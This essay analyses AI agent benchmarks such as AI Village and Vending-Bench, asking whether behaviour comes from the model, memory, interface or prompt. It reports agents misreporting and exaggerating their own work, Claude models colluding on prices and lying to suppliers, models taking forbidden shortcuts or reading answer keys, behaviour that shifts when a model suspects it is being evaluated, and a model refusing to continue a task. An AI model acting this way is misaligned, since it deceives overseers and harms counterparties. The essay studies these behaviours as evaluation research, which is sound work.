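The record is more mixed on the habit of blaming the system. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Gemini 3 Pro described the Village as an opponent that "evolves specific resistances" to its work. When the director said that Gemini models were prone to mistaking their own errors for bugs, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, but the volunteer couldn't. The model then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, and left out the director's message.

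Kozobarich and Horwitz are enthusiasts who aren't affiliated with the project, and they call their article far from rigorous. Gemini 3 Pro had also been reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's bug reports in the chat, so the two agents aren't independent cases.

The best-documented example of memory drift in the Village comes from Gemini 3.1. It noticed that agents on a social network for AIs were talking in circles, and it noted which threads to skip. After it compressed its memory, the note had become a long list of threads to avoid in order to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, traced the change by checking the file from before the compression, which contained only the practical version of the note.

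The alarm seems to have come from the summarizing itself, which Gemini 3.1 did. This makes it harder to separate the effect of memory from the effect of the model. If Gemini models tend to write more alarming summaries than other models, then the model produces the behavior through the memory file. Memory is a rival explanation only to the extent that the notes reflect accidents that another instance of the same model would not have had.

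### One misread delivery date

Each run of Vending-Bench starts with empty notes, so an agent's trouble there can't come from an earlier project. In the original benchmark, most derailed runs began with the misread delivery date mentioned earlier, when the agent tried to stock goods that might only arrive later that day. It only needed to wait, but Backlund and Petersson describe some very different reactions:

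| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and refused to go on |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Accused the supplier of not delivering and threatened legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second |
| o3-mini | Searched for someone to fix the problem, and later typed its tool calls as plain text for about 1,300 messages |
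| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gave up and wrote that it was down to its last few dollars, with about half of its starting money left |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Declared the business a failure, then begged for something to do and wrote of "existential dread" |

(Haiku's mistake was slightly different. It had checked the inventory only once, before the goods arrived.)

Two more Gemini versions expressed despair in a scaffold with no mouse, screen or group chat like the Village's. The despair in the Village is therefore less likely to have come only from one agent's notes or from a graphical interface.

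The comparison is also weak because Backlund and Petersson picked these runs as illustrations and don't report how many of each model's five runs contained despair. Gemini 2.0 Flash was their example of a recovery as well. It began to narrate its situation as a story, noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

The other half of the Gemini claim, that the agents mistake working systems for broken ones, fits the Claude runs surprisingly well. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to imaginary executives about a "critical system failure" when nothing was broken. From Vending-Bench alone, observers might have concluded that this tendency belongs to Claude agents instead.

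### Rejecting every answer

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) made the most careful comparison between families in *Gemma Needs Help*, using ordinary chats rather than agents. They gave nine models puzzles and questions and rejected every answer. Many of the puzzles were impossible. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and two versions of Gemma, Google's line of openly available models. A Claude model scored 4,000 responses per tested model for frustration on a scale from 0 to 10.

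After eight turns, more than 70 percent of conversations with the larger Gemma model had reached a score of 5 or more, compared with less than 1 percent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini lines. The two Gemini models also showed more distress than the other families, with spirals of apology and self-criticism, but didn't become incoherent as Gemma sometimes did.

GPT-5-mini rescored 260 responses and came within one point of the original score for 78 percent of them, which matters because a Claude model might be lenient toward Claude. The model families differ more in how often distress appears than in how severe it gets. On the eight-turn puzzles, the highest single score was 6 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3.

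To find the source of the difference, Soligo and colleagues compared the finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo with the raw versions, which have learned only to continue text. The raw models were similar, but further training made Gemma more prone to distress and the other two less so. This is good evidence that the difference comes from how Google trained Gemma. Additional training on just 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers then cut the share of Gemma's responses that were highly frustrated from 35 to 0.3 percent. Because the trait is so easy to remove, it could well disappear from one version to the next.

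The tests differ from the Village because Gemma faced rejections, while Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Village mostly faced buttons that didn't work. When Soligo and colleagues replaced the rejections with neutral replies such as "Okay", Gemma stayed calm even on impossible puzzles, so being stuck was not enough to upset it. Nobody has shown that a failed click affects a model in the same way as a person saying "wrong".

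### Editing the history

These chat experiments also bear on memory, because researchers can edit a conversation's history, which nobody has reported doing with a village agent's notes. Soligo and colleagues found that Gemma's own earlier replies amplified its distress. When they hid those replies but left the rejections in place, about 14 percent of responses were highly frustrated by the fifth turn, compared with about 80 percent when Gemma could see what it had written.

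The format of the history hardly mattered. Putting the whole conversation into a single message, with the earlier replies quoted as text, produced about as much frustration as a normal chat. This variant most resembles a memory file, which the model also receives as text in its prompt.

In *Gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, Shah's team tried the reverse. They took conversations in which Gemma 3 was already frustrated, rewrote its earlier replies to be calm, and kept rejecting its answers. High frustration returned within five to seven turns. Shah concludes that frustration is "regenerated situationally" and not stored in the conversation history.

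This fits the Village's experience with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where corrections helped only for a while. It also fits the experiment with hidden replies, if a model's own words speed up the spiral but aren't necessary for it. In that case, calming notes would delay despair in a susceptible model that keeps failing, but wouldn't prevent it.

Dhoot and Shah, in *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, found that Gemma 4 becomes much less frustrated than Gemma 3, though still slightly more than other models. When they replaced the first six replies with frustrated ones, Gemma 3 continued in the same tone, while Gemma 4's frustration dropped sharply. So the same kind of history affects Gemma 3 much more than Gemma 4.

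Soligo and colleagues also had several models continue extremely distressed text that Gemma had written and another model had paraphrased. None of them, including Qwen and OLMo, recovered consistently. When the history is mild, the choice of model seems to make most of the difference, but a distressed enough history may lead even normally calm models to produce distressed output.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) makes the cleanest comparison by giving identical histories to Gemma 3 and a version of it trained further on its own narrated solutions. The retrained model showed less frustration and broke fewer rules, and because the histories were identical, earlier events in the conversation could not explain the difference. In the same study, rejection alone increased how often the original model read a forbidden answer key by 38 percentage points, so despair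 can affect what a model does as well as its tone.

### Reports from coding tools

Users of coding tools have seen similar behavior from Gemini. Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders* describes someone who left Gemini working on a compiler in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and came back to find it stuck in a loop. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* quotes outputs in which Gemini called itself a failure and a disgrace to its profession, its species and all universes. Google treated this as a bug to fix.

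Such reports are anecdotes, and people share them because they are funny, so a Claude agent that fails calmly goes unreported. The reports still show that the behavior occurs in a product with different tools and instructions from the Village's.

In the Village's gaming contest, most agents played between one and five games. Tekofsky told Thing of Things that Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about twenty and declared them all broken. One was an idle game, which needs no input from the player. The agent was the same instance with the same memory file, so this adds little evidence that the model itself is at fault.

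### What agreement across scaffolds adds

Each of these settings has a weakness that a skeptic could use to explain it away. The Village has one instance with a long memory, Vending-Bench has a few hand-picked runs, the chat tests have no tools, and the coding reports come from people who chose to post them. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory file can't have caused the despair in Vending-Bench, and an unresponsive button can't have caused it in a chat. In all of these cases, a Google model keeps failing and can see a record of its failures.

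These results agree less than they appear to, because the studies differ in model version as well as setting. Vending-Bench tested Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, while the Village and the chat tests used Gemini 2.5. The most detailed experiments are on Gemma, a related model line that may have been trained differently. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both a long-running village and a controlled comparison with other families.

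I would attribute that version's behavior mostly to the model, with memory amplifying it. The evidence for a family-wide pattern covers several versions up to 2.5 and then weakens. Gemini 3 Pro persisted without distress in the same Village, and Gemma changed in much the same way between versions 3 and 4.

### Fresh instances and swapped notes

Two experiments would answer the Village's question much more directly. The first would start several instances of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same scaffold, with the same goal and blank notes, and count how many despair. If nearly all of them do, the old notes aren't needed to produce despair. If only one in ten does, the famous agent's despair was an unlikely outcome.

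The second is to give one model's memory file to another. The simplest version crosses two models with two sets of notes:

| Combination | If only the notes matter | If only the model matters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own notes | Despair | Despair |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a Claude agent's notes | Calm | Despair |
| Claude with Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes | Despair | Calm |
| Claude with its own notes | Calm | Calm |

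If only the first combination leads to despair, the behavior takes both the model and the notes, which is an interaction.

Gemini's file begins with Gemini's name, so a Claude agent given the file would be told that it is Gemini unless someone edited that line. Claude might also click more accurately than Gemini and soon find evidence that the buttons work. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers would have to make the same share of clicks fail for both models. Each combination would also need several runs.

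The Village's staff can already run "side villages", in which agents start with fresh memories. In one, Tekofsky asked every model to open a Twitter account. The Claude agents all either got stuck or declined, some on ethical grounds. Tekofsky told Thing of Things that the long-running agents sometimes don't object to things that fresh agents object to. So history changes the behavior of Claude agents too. But no side village testing Gemini for despair appears to be public.

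*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) exchanged the memories and personas of two simulated agents, one of which had an authoritarian persona. Changing only the authoritarian agent's persona had about the same effect as changing only its memory (0.22 and 0.24 on the study's scale). Because the persona is part of the instructions, not the model, this doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of the model.

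*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) comes closer to the right design. It replaces the model partway through a series of sessions, keeps the previous model's history, and compares the new model's results with the results it gets when working from its own history. It also separately compares only the cases where both models had succeeded and failed in the same earlier sessions. That control would be useful in studying Gemini, because it separates the effect of how a model writes about its failures from the effect of having failed more often. But the study measures success at shopping, travel planning and web search, not distress.

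AI Village has published the data from more than 1,427 hours of Gemini 2.5 Pro running in the Village, so outside researchers could try the swap on that model as long as Google keeps it available.

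## Action interfaces and response speed

Some models handle one action interface much better than another, and observers who see only the result can mistake that gap in skill for a trait. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote notes about broken buttons because its clicks had missed. An agent that could list products by typing a command would not have needed to click, and perhaps would not have recorded any bugs.

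### Screen, terminal and function calls

When an agent uses a screen and mouse, the scaffold sends the model a screenshot. The model answers with an action, such as a click at pixel position [204, 432]. The scaffold clicks there and sends a new screenshot. If the click landed beside the button, the new screenshot looks almost the same, and the model has to work out whether it missed or the button doesn't work.

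With a terminal, the model writes a command as text and gets text back. A mistake usually produces an error message, which makes it easier for the model to tell its own error from a fault in the system.

With function calls, the application first tells the model which functions exist. Google's *Using Tools with Gemini API* describes the rest of the exchange. To look up the status of order 123, for example, the model returns structured text with the function's name, its inputs and a unique ID. The application runs the function and sends back the result under the same ID. If the model gets the format wrong, the function doesn't run.

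One action interface can be layered on top of another. In the Village, an agent apparently has to make a correctly formatted function call even to press a key, so formatting errors can stop it from using a computer even if it always chooses the right place to click.

Small differences in accuracy compound over a long task. Suppose that listing a product takes 30 clicks and that a single miss ruins the attempt. An agent that hits its target 99 percent of the time will succeed in 74 percent of attempts (0.99³⁰), while one that hits it 95 percent of the time will succeed in 21 percent. If the same job takes three typed commands and the error rates stay the same, the success rates are 97 and 86 percent. Real agents can often recover from a miss, so the gap in clicking tasks is usually smaller, but it may still be much larger on a website than in a terminal.

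### Skill gaps that look like traits

Missed clicks can make an agent look inventive as well as discouraged. During a chess tournament in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro seemed to think that a human was operating its computer and suggested that this person get some coffee. It explained, "The machine is fine; the operator was clumsy." Tekofsky lists this among the bizarre solutions that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes invents. The model would have had nothing to explain if its clicks had landed, but it also contributed to the behavior, since other agents misclicked in the same tournament without imagining a human operator.

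A personality test that Grok 4 took in the Village is an even clearer example. According to AI Digest's *Grok 4*, a profile written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent spent days trying to scroll to the first question but kept landing on later ones. It finally answered "uncertain" to every question and scored at the 50th percentile on every trait. Someone who saw only the scores, and didn't know about the trouble with scrolling, might conclude that Grok is indecisive.

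Badly formatted tool calls can make an agent look passive. In the Vending-Bench run where o3-mini typed its tool calls as plain text, the model kept writing that it would advance to the next day, and the scaffold kept sending its usual reminder. This went on for about 1,300 messages, presumably roughly half of them reminders.

The messages show that o3-mini kept trying to continue, although the sales chart alone would suggest that it had lost interest in its shop, which would fit the claim that OpenAI agents neglect their goals. The reminder didn't mention the format, and each failed attempt stayed in the history that the model reread, where it may have served as an example for the next one. A scaffold that explained the mistake might have ended the problem after one message. Backlund and Petersson report that o3-mini increased its net worth in four of its five runs, so it was able to call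 tools in general.

### Talkativeness and connection speed

Software sends requests to a model and receives its output through an *API* (application programming interface). Some APIs respond faster than others. The Village runs for a fixed number of hours a day, so an agent with a faster API gets more turns.

If one model answers in 5 seconds and another in 20, the first gets 720 turns an hour and the second 180. If both send a chat message on one turn in twenty, the first sends 36 messages an hour and the second 9. The first looks four times as talkative, although both are equally likely to send a message on any given turn.

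In *The AI Village in Numbers*, Tekofsky analyzed the chat of 12 agents over 24 weeks. Only o4-mini sent messages at a higher rate than GPT-4.1, and it was in the Village for just two hours, which it spent flooding the chat. Tekofsky attributes the differences in chattiness mostly to API speeds and scaffolding rather than the models' decisions.

AI Digest's agent profiles nevertheless present messages per hour as a rough proxy for how "social" a model is. On Grok 4's page, the rates range from 33.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 10.6 for GPT-5, with o3 at 12.8 and the Claude agents between 16.3 and 29.6. The low rates for o3 and GPT-5 are not enough to conclude that OpenAI agents in general are reserved, since GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model.

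Counting messages per action would remove much of the effect of speed. Grok 4, for example, sent 3,143 messages and took 13,764 computer actions, or one message for every 4.4 actions. Calculating this ratio for every agent would give a better measure of how social they are. It would still be imperfect, because an agent that needs 40 attempts to delete a word also takes more actions.

Speed also affects how much an agent gets done. Tekofsky found that Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly double the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finishing 15 chess matches to Sonnet's 8. She attributes this to more reliable and effective actions, though faster responses may also have helped. In the original Vending-Bench, by contrast, only simulated time counts, so a slow model loses no selling time.

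The API used to reach a model may also affect how well it runs a shop. Aigazine, an AI news site, reported that Andon Labs ran Kimi K2 Thinking on Vending-Bench through a third party's API and then through that of its developer, Moonshot, and that the model did better through Moonshot's. Differences in how the two services handled tool calls might explain the gap, but the report is a weak source and doesn't give enough detail to rule out chance.

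### The "Custom Tools" version of Gemini 3.1 Pro

The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard has a separate entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro "Custom Tools". The label matches a second endpoint, or address, where developers can reach the model. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* dates the standard version to February 19, 2026, and the custom-tools version to February 23, and lists both at the same price.

According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*, the alternative version is for developers who combine bash, a common terminal language, with their own functions. It is better at prioritizing those functions, such as one for viewing a file. This suggests that the standard version tends to run a terminal command when the developer would rather it used the function. Google also warns that the alternative version's quality may fluctuate in uses that don't benefit from such tools.

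A shop agent works almost entirely through custom functions, which is probably why Andon Labs tested the custom-tools version. But Andon Labs doesn't mention a terminal in its description of the shop. If the agent has no terminal to overuse, this version loses its main advantage and could do better or worse than the standard one.

Neither version made the top ten on the leaderboard Andon Labs showed in September 2026, so both earned less than the tenth-place total of $7,343. This doesn't show which of the two was ahead.

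Whatever the gap between them, the two endpoints make it harder to say what counts as a model version. Within four days, Google offered two versions of Gemini under almost the same name that differed in their preference for terminal commands over ready-made tools. That preference may therefore not be a stable habit of Gemini agents.

### Do Claude agents lead on real-world goals?

Tekofsky's claim that Claude agents led on nearly every goal in 2025 rests on several results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the $2,000 in the first charity drive. Claude Opus 4 set up much of the live event in the park, then won the merchandise contest with a profit of $126, against about $40 for its competitors. In the gaming contest, it also had the only win that Tekofsky considers skillful. Later, Claude Opus 4.5 had the most popular newsletter, with 98 subscribers after a week. Other models clearly won only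 two goals: o3 won the debates, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won at chess.

Most of these are external results, such as money and subscribers, which matters because Claude agents exaggerate their achievements. Opus 4 once claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them.

The screen-based interface weakens some of the evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's misclicks kept it from listing a product for most of two weeks, so the merchandise contest is weak evidence of whether Claude or Gemini is better at choosing, pricing and promoting T-shirts. The charity total has a different weakness because it depended on people who were active in the chat. More capable models raised less money in the Village's 2026 fundraiser.

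The two goals that Claude agents lost were debate and chess. Debating takes place in text, with hardly any clicking, and DeepSeek played chess from a terminal. If Claude's lead came largely from better control of a screen, we would expect it to shrink on goals like these. But two goals are very few, and o3 may just be good at arguing. Tekofsky notes that o3 had an unusually rich vocabulary and also won games of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation.

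By September 2025, two of the four agents with more than 200 hours in the Village were Claude models, so a Claude agent would have won about half of the contests among those four even if all four were equally good.

### Chess by mouse and by API

Of the events in the Village's record, the chess tournament comes closest to testing the same models through two interfaces. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, another summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes five days of play on Lichess.

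At first, most agents tried to move the chess pieces on the screen. They clicked the wrong coordinates, misread positions, attempted illegal moves and reported that the site was broken. Blaming the system was common among the agents, not confined to Gemini. Some then found that typing their moves helped. Toward the end of the week, nearly every agent switched to sending moves to the Lichess API with typed commands.

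Claude Opus 4.5 made no moves on the website in 28 consecutive sessions. It then created an access token for the API and succeeded immediately. Its total rose from 8 moves to 91, with exchanges taking 2 to 5 seconds each.

The change of interface is by far the most likely cause of the improvement, because the model, its memory file and the website all stayed the same. The size of the jump is less informative, because most of the agent's opponents had also switched to the API, and an agent can't move until its opponent has moved. The agents had also been learning for several days, and a count of moves doesn't measure how well an agent plays, only how quickly.

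DeepSeek couldn't see the website, which seemed to exclude it from the tournament. After several access tokens failed, a staff member supplied one that worked, and DeepSeek wrote a program that checked for new moves every 30 seconds and ran for more than 24 hours. Being unable to see the site led DeepSeek straight to this method, which the other agents discovered days later.

DeepSeek also used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Tekofsky found that the only checkmates in the tournament came from agents that let Stockfish choose their moves. DeepSeek's win is therefore evidence that it could connect two pieces of software, but almost no evidence of how well it plays chess. The win is also a poor counterexample to the claim that Claude agents lead.

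At the other extreme, GPT-5 spent the week trying to log in and didn't play a single game, because the login emails it was waiting for never arrived. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew and wrote commentary about the platform's "systemic collapse". A results table would show little or no chess for both agents, but those results would have little to do with their ability to play.

Having only a terminal probably explains just some of DeepSeek's later behavior. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, a profile updated in late 2026, claims that this limit "shaped everything after". That is plausible for habits such as writing programs that wait for another agent to post a link. It is much less plausible for behavior that a terminal doesn't require, such as awarding itself points for the quality of its relationships or posting eight more status updates after other agents had twice asked it to stop.

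There appears to be no public controlled comparison of Village models working through a screen and through a terminal. The Village ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both the Village's usual scaffold and Claude Code, which works through a terminal, but the two scaffolds differ in more than the interface. A better test would give several models the same goal twice, starting with blank notes each time, once with only a screen and once with only typed commands, and check whether Claude's lead shrinks.

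### Grok 4 and the retirement rule

Grok 4 spent 166 active hours in the Village between August and October 2025. It did well in the debates, but on the computer it often repeated one action 30 to 50 times with tiny changes in syntax. It spent a whole day trying to delete placeholder text from a document. When it tried to hold down Backspace, it got errors such as "Duration must be a number." The organizers retired it because, in Tekofsky's words, it "couldn't figure out our function calls".

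This looks like a poor fit between one version and one scaffold. With other scaffolds, Grok 4 fixed more than half of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, which required using tools. Later Grok versions don't have the problem. AI Digest's *Grok 4.5* describes an agent that has published more than 3,000 news dispatches and regularly runs other agents' programs to check their results. In September 2026, Grok 4.7 earned more than Claude Opus 5.5 in Vending-Bench 2, the first time a Grok model had beaten the newest Claude Opus there, according to Andon Labs.

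When organizers retire agents that can't use the tools, they create a selection effect, because the remaining agents differ systematically from the original group. Suppose five agents score 60, 50, 40, 30 and 0 on a goal, and the organizers retire the one that scored 0. The average rises from 36 to 45, so the interface seems to cause less trouble than before.

The rule of removing the weakest agent can't have created Claude's lead, because it doesn't change who comes first, but it does affect how people explain the agents' behavior. When an agent fails at nearly every action, observers recognize a problem with the tools, and the agent is removed. An agent that fails at a third of its actions stays for months, and observers come to mistake its interface problems for a gloomy, stubborn or eccentric personality.

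A retired agent also misses later changes. Grok 4 left about seven weeks before the chess tournament, where several agents that couldn't click were able to play by typing commands. Grok 4 might have done well with typed commands, or it might have gotten their format wrong too.

The organizers removed o3 for a different reason, after it had repeatedly spread false information. o3 had been a strong competitor, one of only two models to clearly beat the Claude agents at a goal.

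### Is handling the interface part of the model?

One could reply that clicking accurately is a property of the model like any other. If Claude agents get more done because they click the right buttons, someone who wants an agent to work on ordinary websites should still prefer them.

I think this is right about ability. Screen control was a real skill in 2025, and Claude had a real advantage in it. But this supports a narrower claim, that Claude agents achieved more through a general-purpose scaffold that relied heavily on a screen. Tekofsky similarly writes that agents that struggle with a graphical interface would probably do better on text-only or API-only tasks. The ranking of agents could be different on those tasks.

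The reply fails for claims about a model's disposition. If an agent stops looking passive once its tool calls go through, it looked passive because the calls were failing. Similarly, a faster connection doesn't make a model more sociable.

The interface doesn't explain everything an agent does after a failure. After dozens of syntax errors, Grok 4 kept trying and sent friendly messages to the other agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to misclicks by publicly pleading for help. That difference might well reflect the models, but measuring it would again require making both fail equally often.

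### Claude agents in other interfaces

Claude models no longer lead Vending-Bench 2, where agents act through function calls, and Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th there in November, according to 新智元. If Claude's lead didn't depend on the interface, it should appear there too. The result shows that the lead isn't general, but it doesn't refute the 2025 claim, because the newer models or the different task could explain it as well as the interface could.

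Make Me a Million-Bench is closer to the Village's goals because its agents run real businesses. Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses made 11 of the 12 sales that Andon Labs lists, and Gemini 4 Neon's made the other. But the agents were competing for profit, and by that measure Claude came second to GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude's businesses lost about $203 each on average, which was less than Gemini's $256 but more than twice as much as Astra's. One Claude business sold two same-day funeral programs and lost $503.

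## Prompts, operator interventions and messages from other agents

An agent reads instructions written by the testbed's builders, and the people who run the testbed may also send it advice. In a village or an arena, it also reads messages from other agents. Changing any of this text can change what the agent does, even when its model stays the same.

The problem is most serious for the claim that Claude models lie and collude in shops while GPT models do not, because the agents' instructions in those shops reward only money.

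### Instructions to make money

A *system prompt* is the standing set of instructions that a scaffold places before everything else the model reads. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs uses it to tell each agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", and includes the words "do whatever it takes". Agents in the Arena may face more pressure. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety reports, the Arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down underperforming agents.

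Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Claude Opus 4.6 organized a price cartel in the Arena, sent competitors to expensive suppliers (which it denied months later), and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals desperate for stock. The headline links the cartel to the instruction to maximize profits, while the claim about model families attributes such conduct to Claude.

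The instruction may be partly to blame when an agent lies to a supplier. An agent that takes the shop for a game and its prompt for the rules might lie as poker players bluff, and nobody thinks bluffing makes them dishonest people. But poker players have all agreed to the bluffing, and nothing in the published instructions indicates that suppliers have. An employee whose boss says "do whatever it takes" would normally assume that fraud is still out of the question.

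A model given this prompt can get a high score without lying. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance in the September 2026 comparison and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both lied to suppliers, though Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time. So versions differ under much the same instructions, even within a family. Comparing them under a common prompt can't show whether they differ in honesty or in what they think they have permission to do.

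### How the same words become different instructions

The instruction "Do whatever it takes" doesn't specify, for example, whether the law applies or whether the employer would want to hear about a dishonest deal. A model fills these gaps with what it learned in training, which differs between developers. One model may have learned to treat the stated goal as a complete account of what its employer wants, while another may have learned to apply ordinary business ethics unless told otherwise. Because the two models would interpret the same prompt differently, giving them identical prompts doesn't remove the interaction between model and prompt.

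Researchers can change a prompt's wording to test whether a model's lies come from how it interprets its instructions. If the model stops lying once the prompt forbids it, they probably do, but if it keeps lying, that explanation no longer works. No run of Vending-Bench with an explicit ban on lying and collusion appears to be public, but there are simpler experiments on pricing.

In these experiments, two or more sellers repeatedly set prices for competing products. The usual benchmark is the *Nash equilibrium*, the set of prices at which no seller can gain by changing only its own. Prices that stay above this level suggest collusion, even if the sellers never communicate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that seemingly innocuous phrases in the prompt substantially affected how far agents' prices rose above competitive levels.

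*Position* (2026), which argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions, tests several prompts on a small DeepSeek model playing against itself. Telling the model to maximize profits, without mentioning collusion, was enough to keep prices above the equilibrium over 300 rounds. Openly encouraging collusion raised profits by 38 percent, while merely suggesting collusive practices lowered them slightly, if at all. When told to minimize its profit, the model still seemed to act as if profit had to stay positive. GPT-5.4 responded better than the DeepSeek model to prompts that discouraged collusion.

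An explicit ban can work very well but have side effects. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested pricing agents that were told to avoid collusion but not how. Prices fell below the equilibrium expected under normal competition and settled near the cost of making the product, so the agents gave up almost all their profit. A ban in Vending-Bench could have a similar side effect. A model that read it broadly might stop bargaining hard, which would make it look both more honest and worse at business.

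These pricing agents did little except set prices, whereas a shop agent can also lie about a quote or withhold a refund. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment closer to open misconduct, in which researchers offered models two secret tools that would give them an advantage over other players in a game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused both tools when the offer described the tools as secret and unfair. When the researchers removed the words about unfairness but kept the tools private and exclusive, Claude accepted one tool every time and the other 49 percent of the time, while Qwen accepted them 58 and 90 percent of the time.

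Both models look principled under the original wording, but under the neutral wording, which one looks worse depends on the tool. Raising ethical concerns in the offer reduced the larger models' acceptance rates to between 0 and 16 percent, but three small models still accepted in 55 to 100 percent of cases. The ability to act on an ethical hint may therefore depend on a model's size as well as its developer.

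The same words can also affect two versions of one family differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of Claude models on a task that made cheating easy and tempting. Claude Fable 5.1 took a forbidden shortcut in 57 percent of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 34 percent. When peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of the prompt, the rate fell to 53 percent for Fable 5.1 and to 7 percent for Fable 5.2.

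The two versions were 23 points apart with the original prompt and 46 points apart with the extra line. Peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison uses a single task. But the contrast is large and comes from two closely related versions, so a single prompt is a poor basis for ranking whole families on honesty.

An explicit ban doesn't make every model behave alike. Akkil and colleagues prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception in all of Emergence World's towns, but the results differed greatly between towns. The prompt also invited crime, however, so this is not a clean test of a ban.

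### Knowing that the shop is a simulation

Some agents write in their reasoning that their customers and suppliers aren't real, so from the agent's point of view, lying to them is different from lying to a real person. In June 2026, Andon Labs quoted Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because customers were part of the simulation. AI Engineer (2026), a conference page summarizing a talk by Petersson of Andon Labs, gives a similar example about refunding a defective item. According to the summary, an evaluator can't tell whether the test shows how the agent would treat a real customer or only how it behaves when it thinks nobody can get hurt.

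Simulation awareness doesn't fully excuse Fable 5's behavior. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a price-fixing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also refused when Andon Labs tried to get it to commit insurance fraud in another business simulation. If Fable 5 had thought nothing in a simulation matters, it should have been willing to defraud a simulated insurer.

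Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the misconduct, since soft deception and unspoken price-fixing are harder to catch than fraud. Training may instead have taught the model to recognize insurance fraud as a crime but left its judgment of hard bargaining less certain. Varying how closely the simulation monitors each act would help distinguish these explanations.

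Awareness can also make an agent think about the simulation's rules instead of about right and wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 considered whether collusion was "something I'd get reported for", noted that the simulation allowed messages between competitors, and colluded. On another occasion it declined because colluding was risky and probably against the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated reason was that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Andon Labs sees this as a change in motivation between earlier and later Claude models.

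Two agents that refuse to collude may therefore behave very differently in other settings. One that refuses to avoid punishment might collude once it has evidence that nobody enforces the rules, while one that refuses on principle presumably would not. Reading an agent's reasoning helps tell these cases apart, but the written reasoning may not be the whole cause of its decision.

Peralice found that mentioning a benchmark reduced cheating, which looks like the opposite of Andon Labs' examples, but the two don't necessarily conflict. An agent may infer that misconduct does no harm if it believes nobody around it is real, and that misconduct will count against it if it believes its behavior is being measured. An agent in Vending-Bench might believe either or both, and the weight it gives each could differ by version.

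Suspicion can also affect a model's business decisions. As 新智元 points out, Fable 5.2's suspicions about the shop were partly correct, since Andon Labs warns of dishonest and failing suppliers in its description of the benchmark. A model that distrusts everyone avoids some scams, but it may pass up good offers.

Agents may believe they are in a simulation even when dealing with the real world. In the AI Village, Tekofsky found that agents in late 2025 more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro gave the date and added "in this simulation", although Village agents can email real people. The belief that they are in a simulation may therefore also affect how agents behave in the real world.

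The available figures on evaluation awareness don't allow a comparison between model families. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a reviewer also examined the model's internal processing. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. Cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness affected a choice but gives little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behavior. Without similar measurements for GPT models, nobody can say how much of the contrast between Claude and GPT in shops comes from one family treating the situation as a simulation more often.

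### Help for agents that get stuck

In a simulated shop, all agents start with the same instructions and usually get no help from the staff. In the Village, the operators step in when something goes wrong, and they tend to give the most attention to the agents that have the most problems.

Suppose that two agents would sell 10 and 2 T-shirts if left alone, but the staff notice that the second is stuck and fix its problem, so it sells 6. The measured gap is then 4 instead of 8. Helping struggling agents makes models look more alike than they are. But if the staff help only the agents that complain loudly, an agent that fails quietly will look worse than one that publicly asks for help.

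Gemini 2.5 Pro made its sales in the merchandise contest only after the staff had helped it, and DeepSeek-V3.2's chess win depended on an access token from the staff. Neither result shows what the model would have done alone.

Visitors to the public chat also helped the agents, notably in the charity drive that Claude 3.7 Sonnet led. People choose whom to talk to, so Sonnet may have raised more because it attracted more helpful visitors. Attracting help is useful, but it is a different ability from raising money unaided.

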